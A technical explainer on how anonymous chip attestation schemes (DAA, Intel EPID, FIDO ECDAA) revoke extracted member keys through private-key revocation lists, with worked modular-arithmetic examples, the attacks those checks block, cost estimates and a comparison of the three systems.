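# Private-key revocation lists in anonymous chip attestation and the need to recover extracted keys

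## What is anonymous chip attestation, and why can a verifier not ban a chip by name?

Attestation is how a chip proves to a remote party, called the verifier, that it is genuine and, often, what configuration it is in. The chip signs a statement with its secret key, and the verifier checks the signature and decides whether to accept the statement. Anonymous attestation proves that the signer belongs to a group of genuine chips without showing which chip signed.

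The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* gives the standard examples. A bank's system might refuse to transact with a machine that is not in a known good state, and a hospital's might refuse to send it patient records. Brickell and Li (2009), in *Enhanced Privacy ID*, add the case of a media server that is about to send a decryption key. The server needs to check whether real hardware will protect the key or whether the recipient is a software emulator.

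A serial number reliably identifies a chip only when the verifier can physically inspect the device. Over a network, anyone can copy a serial number or forge a favorable report about a machine's configuration, but an attacker cannot produce a valid signature on that report without the chip's secret key. Attestation therefore depends on the key staying inside the chip. Brickell and Li, who worked at Intel, treat this as a precondition because, if attackers could extract keys easily, there would be no secure way to authenticate hardware remotely. Revocation, the withdrawal of trust from a key, is meant for the rare chip whose protection fails.

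### Four designs, and what each lets a verifier ban

The simplest way to hide which chip signed is to put the same key in every chip, but Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, says this would never work in practice. Once someone extracts the key from one chip and publishes it, verifiers can no longer tell real chips from fakes, and banning the key would also ban every honest chip.

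Manufacturers use a milder version anyway, with one key per batch. *Keys and Credentials*, part of Android's compatibility rules, requires makers to share each attestation key among enough devices that it cannot serve as a device identifier. They can comply by using one key for the first 100,000 units of a product and, optionally, a new one for each further 100,000. According to *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019), Google treats accidental disclosure, mishandling or suspected extraction as grounds for revoking such a key at once, and publishes a list of revoked and suspended keys for app developers to consult.

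Such leaks can happen without anyone attacking a chip. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes how a phone maker or supplier can let plaintext key material out of controlled testing. Someone then copies it onto other devices, which produce attestations that look valid until Google revokes the key. Revocation affects every phone in the batch, and Google acknowledged on the Android Developers Blog (2022) that this can have a large impact on their users. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for login devices, raises the same concern about its own batch keys and adds that the risk may be unacceptable for a large enough batch.

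A manufacturer can give each chip its own key pair and certify the public key. A verifier can then ban a compromised chip by refusing its certificate, without affecting other owners. Brickell and Li grant that this design is secure and scales, but object that the certificate also identifies the chip every time it is used, so a verifier can trace the device and everything it does. The trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip built into laptops and other computers, has such an identifying key, called the endorsement key. If a TPM signed with it directly, all its owner's transactions would be linkable.

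The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, first tried to solve this problem with an intermediary called the privacy certification authority, or Privacy CA. The authority has a list of the endorsement keys of all valid TPMs. To deal with a verifier, a TPM generates a fresh key pair, sends the public key to the authority, and authenticates it with the endorsement key. If the endorsement key is on the list, the authority certifies the fresh key. The verifier sees only the fresh public key and its certificate.

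The authority can still ban a chip here, rather than the verifier. Camenisch gives two ways. If an extracted endorsement key becomes public, the authority removes the matching entry from its list. If an implausible number of requests arrive under one endorsement key, the authority can start refusing them, based on the threshold in its risk policy.

The authority takes part in every transaction, so it has to be constantly online, yet as secure as a certification authority that normally works offline. The authority and a verifier can also identify the TPM by combining their records. FIDO's engineers worried about the load, the record the authority would build up of which services each user deals with, and how attractive that record would be to attackers. Camenisch's earlier paper, *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms*, put more weight on trust. The verifier must rely on the authority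 to certify only genuine TPMs, the user must rely on it not to disclose what it knows, and it was not clear who would offer such a service.

That last doubt, about who would run a Privacy CA, has proved only partly justified. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard through which websites accept security keys and passkeys, still lists the Privacy CA among its attestation types under the newer name "Attestation CA". It also lists batch keys and a related type in which an authority issues a separate certificate for each login credential, but not anonymous attestation. Android has also moved away from keys installed at the factory. Each phone generates its own key pair, and the manufacturer uploads the public half to Google's servers. Google later relies on that public key to provision attestation keys, and can stop provisioning them to devices that run software it knows to be compromised. This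 role is much like the Privacy CA's, so finding somebody to run the authority was evidently not the obstacle for a phone platform with one dominant company behind it.

Anonymous attestation removes the intermediary. Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen designed the original scheme, direct anonymous attestation (DAA), and the Trusted Computing Group adopted it in version 1.2 of the TPM specification. Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) extends DAA with more ways to revoke, and FIDO's ECDAA is an elliptic-curve version. The three schemes handle revocation lists differently but involve the same parties and the same sequence of steps.

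### Joining, signing and verifying

The issuer, usually the manufacturer, first creates a single key pair for a whole group of chips. It keeps the private key, which it needs to admit members, and gives the public key to every verifier. In *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture*, a draft internet standard that lapsed in September 2026 while still under review, Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2026) point out that this looks odd to anyone used to certificates, because one public key for the group replaces the identity documents of all the individual devices. They also note that the group has to be large, since a signature from "one of these four chips" hides very little about which chip signed.

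Next, each chip runs a one-time protocol called joining to obtain its credential from the issuer. Joining is not anonymous, and the issuer must confirm that the chip is genuine. This may be trivial on a production line, where the chip is physically present. A remote TPM proves that it is genuine with its endorsement key, and FIDO requires the issuer to check that this key has not already been used in a successful join.

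The chip then picks a secret number, its member key, and sends the issuer only a disguised form of it. The issuer signs the number without seeing it, and this signature is the chip's credential. The issuer knows which chip it has admitted but not the chip's member key, so it has no database of member keys that could leak.

After that, the issuer is no longer involved. To sign a message from the verifier, the chip produces a signature containing a proof that it holds a valid credential on some member key, without revealing the credential or the key. The verifier checks the proof with the group's public key and then consults any revocation lists it holds. If everything passes, the verifier knows that a member of the group signed the message. In FIDO's version, it also learns the device's model, because each issuer key must be used for only one model.

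An attacker who extracts a member key and its credential can do everything the chip could do. A cloned key is an extracted member key used outside its original chip, whether in an emulator, in other hardware or in many places at once. The verifier cannot detect cloning by checking a signature, because the signature comes from a valid member key and does not show where that key is held.

### Two pieces of mathematics

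These schemes depend on raising an element of a mathematical group to a power, which is easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to undo. A group is a collection of elements with a rule for multiplying any two of them to get a third. Raising an element to a power means multiplying it by itself that many times.

A small example shows why this is hard to reverse. Start with 3, keep multiplying by 3, and after each step keep only the remainder on division by 17. The results run 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11, and the size of a result gives no clue to how many steps produced it. With 17, one can try every possibility, but Camenisch mentions secret powers of around 200 bits, or about sixty decimal digits. A small chip can still raise an element to such a power, because repeated squaring takes only a few hundred multiplications. Finding the power from the result is the discrete logarithm problem,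 and nobody knows a practical way to solve it in a well-chosen group.

A chip can publish an element raised to its member key without revealing the key. The schemes also rely on a somewhat stronger assumption, the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Under this assumption, if a chip raises two unrelated random elements to the same secret power, an onlooker cannot tell that the power was the same. Otherwise, an onlooker could link two signatures from the same chip.

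The other tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that the prover knows a secret without revealing anything about the secret. The basic example, which Camenisch sets out in his 2007 chapter, is Schnorr's identification protocol. The chip has published an element raised to a secret power and must show that it knows the power. It picks a random number to use once, raises the same element to that number and sends the result. The verifier replies with a random challenge. The chip multiplies its secret by the challenge, subtracts the product from the random number it picked and sends back the answer. The verifier can check this answer against the elements it has already seen.

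The answer doesn't reveal the secret because the throwaway number masks it. The answer is convincing because anyone who could answer two different challenges after the same opening move could calculate the secret from the two answers, and so effectively knows it. Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one challenge and must guess which one will come. Camenisch suggests ten-bit challenges and eight rounds, which give a cheater a one in 1,024 chance of guessing correctly in each round and about a one in 10^24 chance of doing so in all eight.

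Two refinements turn this into attestation. First, instead of waiting for a challenge, the chip can compute one by putting its opening move and the message through a hash function, a scrambling procedure whose output it cannot steer. The proof then becomes a signature on that message and needs no live exchange. Second, the chip can reuse the same throwaway number in two proofs to show that both involve the same secret. Revocation depends heavily on such combined proofs, which can show, for instance, that the number under the issuer's credential is also the one the chip used elsewhere in the signature.

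### Why there is no name to ban

If a verifier becomes suspicious of a signature, it cannot tell from the signature which chip made it. In many related schemes, called group signatures, a designated manager can "open" a signature and identify the signer. DAA is in effect a group signature with that power removed. The issuer and the verifier cannot identify the chip even by working together, because the chip randomises its credential for each signature and the issuer's records of joining match nothing the verifier has seen.

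Suppose the issuer learns, perhaps from a laboratory report, that a particular chip has been broken. The issuer knows the chip's endorsement key and can look up when the chip joined, but it never learned the chip's member key, so it cannot revoke the key it certified. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007), the paper that introduced EPID, lists this among DAA's limitations. The design deliberately leaves nothing to connect a chip's identity to its signatures.

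Brickell and Li considered restoring the manager's power to open signatures, which would have made revocation much easier. They decided against it because a manager who can open signatures can trace users without their ever finding out. In EPID, users who are not on the revocation lists can be sure that nobody can trace them, including the issuer and the revocation authority. Someone using a cloned key has the same protection until that key is revoked. As Birkholz and colleagues write, "The anonymity property of DAA makes revocation difficult."

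A verifier that wants to exclude a compromised chip therefore needs a way to recognise it without knowing its identity. The oldest way is to use the member key extracted from the chip. The original DAA scheme of 2004 let a verifier that had obtained this key recognise signatures made with it. Three years later, EPID offered a way to revoke a key that nobody had recovered.

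## How does a verifier recognise a signature made with a published key?

A verifier that has an extracted member key can test whether any signature was made with it, because every signature in these schemes includes two group elements, a base ζ and a pseudonym N. The base changes from signature to signature or from verifier to verifier. The pseudonym is the base raised to the power of the chip's member key f, so N = ζ^f.

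Getting f from ζ and N means solving the discrete logarithm problem, but checking a guess is easy. Anyone who suspects that the key is f' can raise ζ to the power f' and see whether the result is N. A private-key revocation list is a list of such guesses, and the verifier works through it as part of checking the signature:

1. The verifier reads ζ and N from the signature and confirms that both belong to the agreed group. If the base is supposed to come from the verifier's name, the verifier also recomputes it and compares.
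2. It checks the proof, which shows that the signer holds a credential on some number f and that N is ζ raised to that same f.
3. It takes each key f' on the list, computes ζ^f' and compares the result with N. If they are equal, the signer used the listed key, and the verifier rejects the signature.

In DAA, EPID and ECDAA, the verifier checks the proof before testing the pseudonym against the list of published keys. The list test is only meaningful if the pseudonym was made with the key certified by the credential, which the proof establishes. Checking the proof first also avoids searching a long list for an invalid signature.

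### A small example

In arithmetic modulo 23, only the remainder on division by 23 is kept after each multiplication. The successive powers of 3 are then 3, 9, 4, 12, 13, 16, 2, 6, 18, 8 and 1, after which they repeat. These eleven numbers form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Because eleven is prime, the successive powers of any of them except 1 also run through all eleven. So if the base is any of those other ten numbers, two different keys between 1 and 10 never give the same pseudonym.

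Suppose one chip has key 7, which someone has extracted, and an honest chip has key 9. Each chip signs twice, once with base 3 and once with base 4. The revocation list contains keys 5 and 7.

| Signer | Base | Pseudonym | Base to the power 5 | Base to the power 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key 7 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 2 | Rejected |
| Key 7 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | Rejected |
| Key 9 | 3 | 18 | 13 | 2 | Passes |
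| Key 9 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 8 | Passes |

The verifier has to redo the calculation for each base. If it had saved 13 and 2 from the first signature and reused them for base 4, it would have missed the stolen key, whose pseudonym is now 8, and rejected the honest chip, whose pseudonym under base 4 happens to be 13. Recalculating avoids both errors, and an unlisted chip can then match only if it happened to pick the same key as a listed one.

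This group has only ten usable keys, so it protects nobody. A verifier could put all ten on its list and identify every chip. Anyone who saw a single signature could recover the key that made it by trying all ten.

Real groups are far larger for this reason. For DAA, Camenisch suggests a 1,632-bit modulus and a subgroup whose order is a 208-bit prime, which allows more than 10^62 keys. These sizes are meant to make computing a discrete logarithm about as hard as factoring the 2,048-bit number on which the issuer's key depends.

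A curve's security doesn't depend only on the number of possible keys. One curve in the FIDO Alliance's specification has a 256-bit order, but according to a note there, it provides only about 96 bits of security, meaning an attack would take roughly 2^96 steps, and nobody should use it any longer.

### The same test in three notations

In the original DAA scheme, which works with ordinary whole numbers modulo a large prime Γ (gamma), the pseudonym is

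N_V = ζ^(f0 + f1·2^104) mod Γ.

The subscript V stands for the verifier. The exponent looks complicated only because the chip stores its member key in two halves of 104 bits each, f0 and f1. Camenisch explains that two short numbers take the issuer less work to sign than one long one, because the issuer has to generate a prime whose size depends on the size of the number being signed. For example, with two-bit halves, the key 7 would split into 3 and 1, since 3 + 1·2^2 = 7. Each entry on the list is a pair of halves, which the verifier recombines before raising ζ to the result.

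EPID moved the scheme to elliptic curves, whose elements are points on a curve rather than plain numbers. The test is the same. In Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (2010), the base is B, the pseudonym is K, and

K = B^f.

The chip draws a fresh random B for every signature. For each listed key f', the verifier checks that K is not equal to B^f'. The algorithm returns "valid", "invalid" or "revoked", so a verifier can tell a bad signature from a good one made with a listed key.

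FIDO's ECDAA writes the relation as

W = S^sk,

where sk is the member key, S the base and W the pseudonym. Here the base comes out of the credential itself. When the chip joins, the issuer gives it a credential made of four elements, A, B, C and D, and D is B raised to the power sk. (This B is unrelated to EPID's base.) To sign, the chip's side picks a random number l and raises all four elements to that power. B becomes S and D becomes W. Since D was B^sk, W is B^(sk·l), which is the same as S^sk.

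In the small group, let B be 3 and sk be 7, so D is 2. With l = 5, S is 3^5 = 13 and W is 2^5 = 9. A verifier with 7 on its list raises 13 to the power 7, gets 9, which matches W, and rejects the signature. The random l disguises the credential but preserves the relation W = S^sk that the verifier tests.

### Why a thief cannot show a different pseudonym

A thief who knows that verifiers have listed a stolen key might try to keep the credential but compute the pseudonym from a different number. The proof prevents this by showing that the credential and the pseudonym use the same number.

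Suppose the thief has key 7 and wants to present 18, the pseudonym of key 9 under base 3, in place of the true pseudonym 2. The proof follows the pattern of Schnorr's protocol, except that in EPID the signer adds the product of secret and challenge to the throwaway number instead of subtracting it. Let the throwaway number be 4. The signer commits to it by computing 3^4 = 12. If the challenge is 5, the answer is 4 + 5·7 = 39, which leaves 6 on division by 11. (Exponents work modulo 11 because the powers repeat after eleven steps.)

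Working modulo 23, the verifier raises 3 to the answer, divides by the pseudonym raised to the challenge, and checks that the result is 12. The check passes with the true pseudonym, 2, because 3^6 is 16, 2^5 is 9, and 16 divided by 9 is 12 (9·12 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23). With 18 in place of 2, the result is 13 and the proof fails.

To make 18 pass, the thief would have to answer 4 + 5·9 = 49, which reduces to 5. But the verifier uses the same answer in a second equation that checks the credential, where only 6 works, so no single answer satisfies both equations.

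A thief could instead prepare the two equations with different throwaway numbers, such as 4 for the credential and 5 for the pseudonym. For a challenge c, the equations require the answers 4 + 7c and 5 + 9c, which agree modulo 11 only when c is 5. The thief cannot choose c, because a hash function produces it. With only eleven possible challenges, the thief could keep trying until c came out as 5, but a 256-bit group has about 10^77, too many for this to work.

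The attacker's remaining option is to forge a credential for a new number. In Camenisch's account, a DAA credential is essentially a root of a number modulo the product of two large primes. The issuer can calculate such roots because it knows the primes. The strong RSA assumption is that nobody else can do so for a random number, even if they can choose which root to take. EPID relies on a comparable assumption for its curves, the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption. If either assumption failed, an attacker could create new members and would not need to steal keys.

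A thief with the extracted key 7 can also evade the test by sending 21 in place of the pseudonym 2. The number 21 is the same as −2 modulo 23. It isn't one of the eleven powers of 3, so no key gives it as a pseudonym, and a verifier with 7 on its list would compute 2 and find no match. The proof can still pass because the verifier raises the pseudonym to the power of the challenge, and the minus sign disappears when the challenge is even. The thief would need about two attempts. Brickell and Li's verifier therefore starts by confirming that B and K are in the right group, and the FIDO specification has a similar check. In the small group, the verifier would raise the pseudonym to the power 11, which gives 1 for every genuine pseudonym but 22 for 21.

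Camenisch calls the resulting property rogue tagging. Informally, it means that a verifier with all of a compromised TPM's secret DAA data can tell whether the party it is dealing with is using that data. The verifier tests for the key, so it doesn't matter which device holds the data.

An informal property like this is hard to turn into a definition that a proof can use. In *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*, Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues observe that insecure protocols could count as secure under the existing security models for DAA. They find this particularly disturbing because DAA is one of the few complex protocols from recent theory that people deploy.

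Brickell and Li make revocation part of their definition of an unforgeable signature. Their attacker can have new chips join, ask any chip for signatures and take the keys of as many chips as it likes. It wins if it produces a new signature that the verifier accepts even though every chip whose key it has is revoked. A chip is revoked if its key is on the private-key list or one of its signatures is on the signature-based list. They prove that no practical attacker wins, given the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption and a hash function that behaves like a random one. For correctness, they also require that a chip that isn't revoked can always produce a signature that verifies.

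### Fresh bases and the privacy of unlisted chips

The test also works when a chip uses a new random base for every signature. The base arrives with the signature, and the verifier raises it to the power of each listed key. The verifier doesn't need to choose the base or have a record of the chip's earlier signatures. A thief can't evade the test by choosing the base, because the stolen key produces a matching pseudonym under any base in the group other than 1, and verifiers reject 1.

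This kind of revocation doesn't need a named base. A named base lets a verifier notice when a pseudonym recurs, without knowing the key. Brickell and Li described the trade-off in their 2007 paper. With random bases, nobody can link two signatures from the same TPM, but a verifier can reject a compromised TPM only after its key has become public.

If a signature matches no key on the list, the verifier learns that the signer's key is not on it. The verifier learns nothing else about the signer, as long as the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds and different signatures use unrelated bases.

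The bases 3 and 4 are related in the small group, because 4 is 3 cubed. Anyone who knows this can cube a chip's pseudonym for base 3 to get its pseudonym for base 4. Cubing 2 gives 8, and cubing 18 gives 13, which links each chip's two signatures without knowledge of the keys. A verifier that could choose its bases freely could set up such a relation in advance and follow chips from one base to the next.

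DAA prevents this by how it produces bases. In Camenisch's description, the computer that contains the TPM either picks the base at random or calculates it by hashing the verifier's name and mapping the result into the subgroup. In the small group, squaring the result would be enough to map it, since the square of any number from 1 to 22 is one of the eleven powers of 3. Nobody can control what the hash produces, so nobody knows what power to raise one name's base to in order to get another's.

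Before using a base it receives, the TPM also checks that the base belongs to the subgroup. If it accepted 22, which is −1 modulo 23, the pseudonym would be 22 for an odd key and 1 for an even one, which would reveal one bit of the key.

For EPID, Brickell and Li define anonymity through a game in which the adversary plays the issuer. The adversary can obtain signatures from any chip and the keys of most chips. It then names two chips whose keys it has not taken, receives a signature from one of them, and has to say which chip made it. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, it can do no noticeably better than guess at random. The adversary may not take either chip's key because the matching test would then reveal which chip signed. The same test can also identify signatures the chip made long before its key came out, so listing a key removes the anonymity of the chip's past signatures.

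### What it costs to check the list

Brickell and Li measure the work in their 2010 scheme in exponentiations, each of which raises a group element to a power. To check a signature, the verifier computes three exponentiations and one pairing, an operation on two curve points that takes more computation and is needed for the credential. Each key on the private-key list adds one exponentiation for the verifier. The chip doesn't receive the list, so its work doesn't grow with the list's length, and it can be a small, slow part with little memory.

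Checking a signature against the list soon becomes the larger part of the verifier's work. Camenisch still expected the check to be efficient because the list would be short, the exponents have only about 200 bits, and verifiers could process entries in batches. The first reason assumes that people rarely extract keys, so the check may be less efficient if they extract them often.

On a 2.8 GHz Intel processor, lib25519 (2026), a software library for the widely used curve Curve25519, takes about 111,000 clock cycles, or 0.04 milliseconds, to raise a new base to a secret power. Curve25519 is about the same size as the 256-bit groups above, but the same operation is probably slower on the curves EPID and ECDAA need, because those must support pairings, while Curve25519's designers chose it for speed.

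P-256, a standard curve common in web security, gives a more cautious figure. SUPERCOP's *Test results for amd64, freshwrap,big, crypto_dh/nistp256* (2026), part of a public collection of cryptographic benchmarks, lists the operation at about 353,000 cycles on a recent Intel core, or about 0.1 milliseconds at an assumed clock speed of 3.5 GHz.

The times below are for checking one signature on a single processor core. The middle column uses the library's timing of about 33,000 cycles for a base prepared in advance.

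| Keys on the list | Curve25519, new base (lib25519) | Curve25519, prepared base (lib25519) | P-256 (SUPERCOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 milliseconds | 1.2 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| 10,000 | 0.4 seconds | 0.12 seconds | 1 second |
| 1,000,000 | 40 seconds | 12 seconds | 100 seconds |

The prepared-base figures are more realistic for a long list. Each signature may bring a new base, but the verifier raises that base to every key on the list, so it can prepare the base once and reuse the results. *gECC* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains the saving. The textbook way to raise a curve point to a 256-bit power takes 256 doublings, which add a point to itself, and on average about 128 further additions. The doublings depend only on the base, so a verifier that has stored their results needs only the additions for each key. For a list of 100 keys, the preparation time would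 reduce the gain.

Xiong and colleagues also use a form of batching called Montgomery's trick. Adding two curve points involves a division modulo a large prime, and finding the inverse for that division takes about a hundred times as long as a multiplication. The trick replaces many inversions with one. For instance, to invert 2 and 3 modulo 23, we multiply them to get 6 and invert that, which gives 4. Then 4·3 = 12 is the inverse of 2, and 4·2 = 8 is the inverse of 3. For a large batch, this reduces the work of adding two points from eleven modular multiplications to about six.

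On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2020, their software reached 11.7 million exponentiations per second with a prepared base, in batches of about 885,000. At that rate, checking a million-key list takes less than a tenth of a second. With a new base for every exponentiation, it reached 6.3 million per second, or about 0.16 seconds for the list. Its arithmetic was tuned to a 256-bit curve without pairings.

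The computation is slower on a pairing-friendly curve with less optimised code. *AutoLab* (2026), a set of engineering tasks for testing AI models, reports that the newer Nvidia H100 took 532 milliseconds to raise each of 262,144 curve points to a 256-bit power by the textbook method and combine the results. That is about 2 microseconds per point, so a million keys would take about 2 seconds.

The batch verification that Camenisch had in mind is a different technique, from Mihir Bellare, Juan Garay and Tal Rabin, and it is less clear how it would help. It checks one random combination of many equations, and if the combination holds, then almost certainly every equation does. But a verifier going through a revocation list expects nearly every comparison to fail and is looking for the one that succeeds, so the combined check would fail whether or not the batch contained a match. Sharing the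 work on the base and sharing the inversions do not have this problem, because the verifier still gets a separate result for each key.

A delay of a tenth of a second is acceptable for a single login, so an ordinary processor can handle occasional checks against even 10,000 keys. The work grows with both the number of signatures and the length of the list. A service that checks 1,000 signatures a second against 10,000 keys needs ten million exponentiations a second. At the Curve25519 speeds above, that would take 120 processor cores with prepared bases and 400 without, or roughly two A100s.

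## How do the lists in TPM attestation, Intel EPID and FIDO ECDAA differ?

Verifiers test for an extracted key the same way in all three systems. The systems differ in who maintains the list, whether the issuer checks it before admitting a chip, and what a verifier can do about a suspicious chip whose key nobody has recovered.

### TPM: a list that needs no authority

In the original DAA scheme, both the issuer and the verifier check the rogue list. Camenisch describes the issuer's check, which happens during joining. The issuer has its own fixed base, ζ_I. The TPM picks its member key f and sends the issuer the pseudonym N_I = ζ_I^f. The issuer raises ζ_I to each key on the rogue list and stops the protocol if any result equals N_I. The TPM must also prove that N_I contains the same f as the disguised number it wants signed, so it can't pass the check with one key and get a credential for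 another.

The issuer's check applies when someone requests a new credential for a stolen key that is already listed, for example after the issuer has replaced its group key. The check mainly protects verifiers whose lists are out of date. A verifier with an up-to-date list would reject the key anyway, because its test ignores the credential.

The fixed base also lets the issuer recognise a member key it has seen before. Camenisch suggests that the issuer should renew a credential for an N_I it has already accepted, but may refuse a TPM that repeatedly presents new N_I values. Without such a limit, a thief who extracted one endorsement key could use it to obtain any number of member keys, and verifiers would need a separate list entry for each.

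Once a member key is public, the issuer can raise ζ_I to that key, search these joining records for the TPM that joined with the result, and refuse that TPM's endorsement key in future. The issuer can therefore identify a chip from its member key, although it can't find the member key from the chip's identity.

Camenisch also points out that nobody has to certify the rogue list. Whoever finds an extracted key can publish it with its credential, and anyone can check that the credential is the issuer's valid signature on that key. A made-up number would fail this check, and nobody can list an honest chip's key without knowing it. The finder needs data from both the TPM, which stores the member key and part of the credential, and the host computer, which stores the rest. Somebody still has to collect the entries and distribute them to verifiers.

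The verifier also decides whether chips may use random bases or must use a named base, and how often the name changes. If it allows random bases, the rogue list is its only defence.

### What TPM 2.0 leaves to others

The first TPMs with anonymous attestation supported only the original DAA scheme. TPM 2.0 is more flexible because the chip does less of the computation. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues explain in *One TPM to Bind Them All* that the chip runs only a core protocol, essentially Schnorr's proof that it knows its member key. Software on the host then builds a complete anonymous signature from the chip's output.

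The `tpm2_commit` command in tpm2-tools performs the first half of this protocol. According to its manual page, *tpm2_commit(1)*, the chip multiplies the curve points it receives and returns intermediate values. The only anonymous scheme the command supports is ECDAA, which here means the chip's part of the calculation, not FIDO's complete scheme.

The chip itself therefore has no rogue list. The designers of the surrounding scheme decide whether to have one, who maintains it and whether the issuer checks it. FIDO's ECDAA is one such scheme, designed to be compatible with TPM 2.0.

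The chip's interface limits which other kinds of revocation are possible. A private-key list needs only a correct pseudonym from the chip. For signature-based revocation, the chip must also raise bases from suspect signatures to its member key to show that the results differ. The original TPM 2.0 specification let the host obtain such a result for any base.

For example, in the small group modulo 23, suppose the chip's key is 7 and the host submits base 3. The chip picks the throwaway number 4, returns 3^4 = 12, and answers the challenge 5 with 6. The host computes 3^6 = 16 and divides by 12 to get 9. This is the fifth power of the number the host wants, which is 3 raised to the chip's key. The host takes the fifth root of 9 in this group and gets 2, without learning the key.

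The host can submit each result as the next base. A single result does little harm, but a long chain of them makes the key easier to calculate. Camenisch and colleagues put the loss at up to a third of the security, which would leave a 256-bit curve with 85 bits instead of the intended 128. Malware on the host could also recognise the chip's past signatures by using the interface to raise each old base to the key and comparing the result with the old pseudonym.

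An earlier proposal would have had the chip accept only bases for which the host could prove it already knew the answer. This would have closed the leak but ruled out signature-based revocation, since the host has no such proof for a base from somebody else's signature. Camenisch and colleagues proposed a revised interface that avoids the leak and still supports signature-based revocation. When they published, the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of their changes and was reviewing the others. The private-key list would have worked under any of these designs.

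### EPID: four lists, checked in order

In Brickell and Li's design for EPID, a revocation manager maintains the lists, but Intel gives this job to the issuer. In practice, the issuer is the Intel Key Generation Facility (iKGF), a subsidiary that Intel describes as the only issuer available. A verifier needs all the issuer's lists, while a chip needs only the signature-based list, because it has to respond to that list when it signs.

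Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation*, part of the 2016 documentation for its EPID software kit, gives the order in which a verifier checks a signature:

1. It confirms that the signer belongs to the group. If not, it doesn't consult any list.
2. It checks whether the issuer has revoked the whole group, and stops if so.
3. It tests the signature against the private-key list, called PrivRL. If a key matches, it skips the signature-based list.
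4. It checks the signer's proofs that it did not make any of the signatures on the signature-based list, called SigRL.
5. It consults its own blacklist, if it has one, which works only for signatures made with a named base.

Each of the issuer's three lists has a version number. Intel tells verifiers to download the lists periodically and check the number to make sure they have the latest version. A verifier with an old list will accept any key that the issuer has listed since.

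The group list covers problems that affect many devices at once. Intel's examples include a manufacturing defect, exposure of the issuer's own private key and a critical vulnerability in the devices. If a vulnerability lets attackers extract keys from every device of one design, listing only the keys that are recovered would miss the rest. Revoking the group blocks every extracted key, but it also bans the honest devices, as with a shared batch key. Intel therefore expects to do this only rarely.

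Intel also gives performance as a reason to replace a group. Each time a chip in the group signs, it must produce an additional proof for every entry on the signature-based list. The issuer therefore tries to keep this list short, partly by using the private-key list. When someone asks the issuer to list a suspect signature, it first tests the signature against the extracted keys it already has. If one matches, the issuer leaves the signature off the list, because verifiers already reject that key. When the issuer receives a newly extracted key, it removes any signatures made with that key from the signature-based list.

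One extracted key may let the issuer remove several entries. EPID signatures are unlinkable by default, so the issuer can't tell whether five suspect signatures came from five chips or from one. With the key, the issuer can check which of them that chip made. If it made all five, every other chip in the group can leave five proofs out of each signature.

The issuer has to know a key to put it on the private-key list. According to Intel's documentation, anyone who identifies a compromised key, such as one exposed online, must communicate it to the issuer. If a chip seems compromised but the issuer doesn't know its key, Intel suggests using the signature-based list.

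In the EPID protocol that Brickell and Li designed, the chip picks its own member key and the issuer never sees it. But Intel also describes bulk provisioning, in which iKGF generates each device's member key and the manufacturer fuses it into the hardware. Devices that join a group later use the joining protocol.

With bulk provisioning, the issuer knows every member key at least briefly. If it kept copies and a record of which device received which key, it could revoke a device it knew to be compromised without anyone extracting the key. It could also test any signature against its copies and so trace every device, which EPID's designers set out to prevent. Intel says the issuer keeps the issuing key so that it can make more member keys, but doesn't mention keeping the member keys.

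### FIDO ECDAA: one list and no named bases

The FIDO Alliance defines the shortest procedure of the three. After checking the proof and the credential, the server checks only the RogueList. If a member key leaks, it is revoked by "adding its value to a RogueList." The section on revocation doesn't specify who maintains or distributes the list.

Unlike the issuer in the original DAA scheme, a FIDO issuer doesn't have to check this list when a device joins. It could, because it receives a base raised to the new member key, but the FIDO Alliance expects it to rely on other evidence. The issuer assumes that a device joining in the factory hasn't been compromised yet. It already has to authenticate a device joining remotely by some other means, such as the device's endorsement key, and can check whether that key has been revoked. The FIDO Alliance calls this more flexible because it doesn't require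 the member key.

This flexibility ends once the device has joined. The issuer plays no part in the device's later signatures, so it can no longer turn the device away if it learns that someone has broken it. In the joining procedure that the FIDO Alliance outlines, the device also ignores later requests to join and keeps its credential through a factory reset. An owner whose key ends up on the RogueList would therefore have no obvious way to get a new key for the same device.

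To protect privacy, the FIDO Alliance left out named bases. A FIDO device creates a separate login key for each service so that services can't link their users' accounts. A recurring pseudonym in attestations could undo this protection, so ECDAA uses a new random base every time. As a result, a server can't count how often a device appears or block one that has misbehaved before. ECDAA also has no signature-based list. Once a device has joined, the only way to exclude that device alone is to use its extracted member key.

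A server can also refuse a whole device model by no longer trusting its issuer key, but this affects everyone who owns that model. Each model has its own issuer key because some devices, including TPMs, can't state their model in the message they sign.

FIDO uses ECDAA only during registration, when a user first links a device to a service, so a server doesn't check the list at later logins. Someone who registers with a cloned key before it is listed will already have a working login when the key is added. A server that had stored the original attestation could test it again, but the procedure doesn't include a second check.

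### The three systems compared

| | TPM (original DAA) | Intel EPID | FIDO ECDAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the list | Rogue list | PrivRL | RogueList |
| Who maintains it | Nobody in particular; anyone can check an entry published with its credential | The issuer, in practice iKGF | Not specified |
| What an entry contains | The member key, in two halves | The member key | The member key |
| Does the issuer check it at joining? | Yes, and it stops if a key matches | No need in bulk provisioning, where the issuer makes the keys | No, it relies on other evidence |
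| Bases | Random or named | Random by default, or named | Random only |
| Other ways to revoke | Limits on how often a pseudonym may appear; refusal at joining | Group list, signature-based list, verifier's own blacklist | Refusal at joining; distrust of a whole model |

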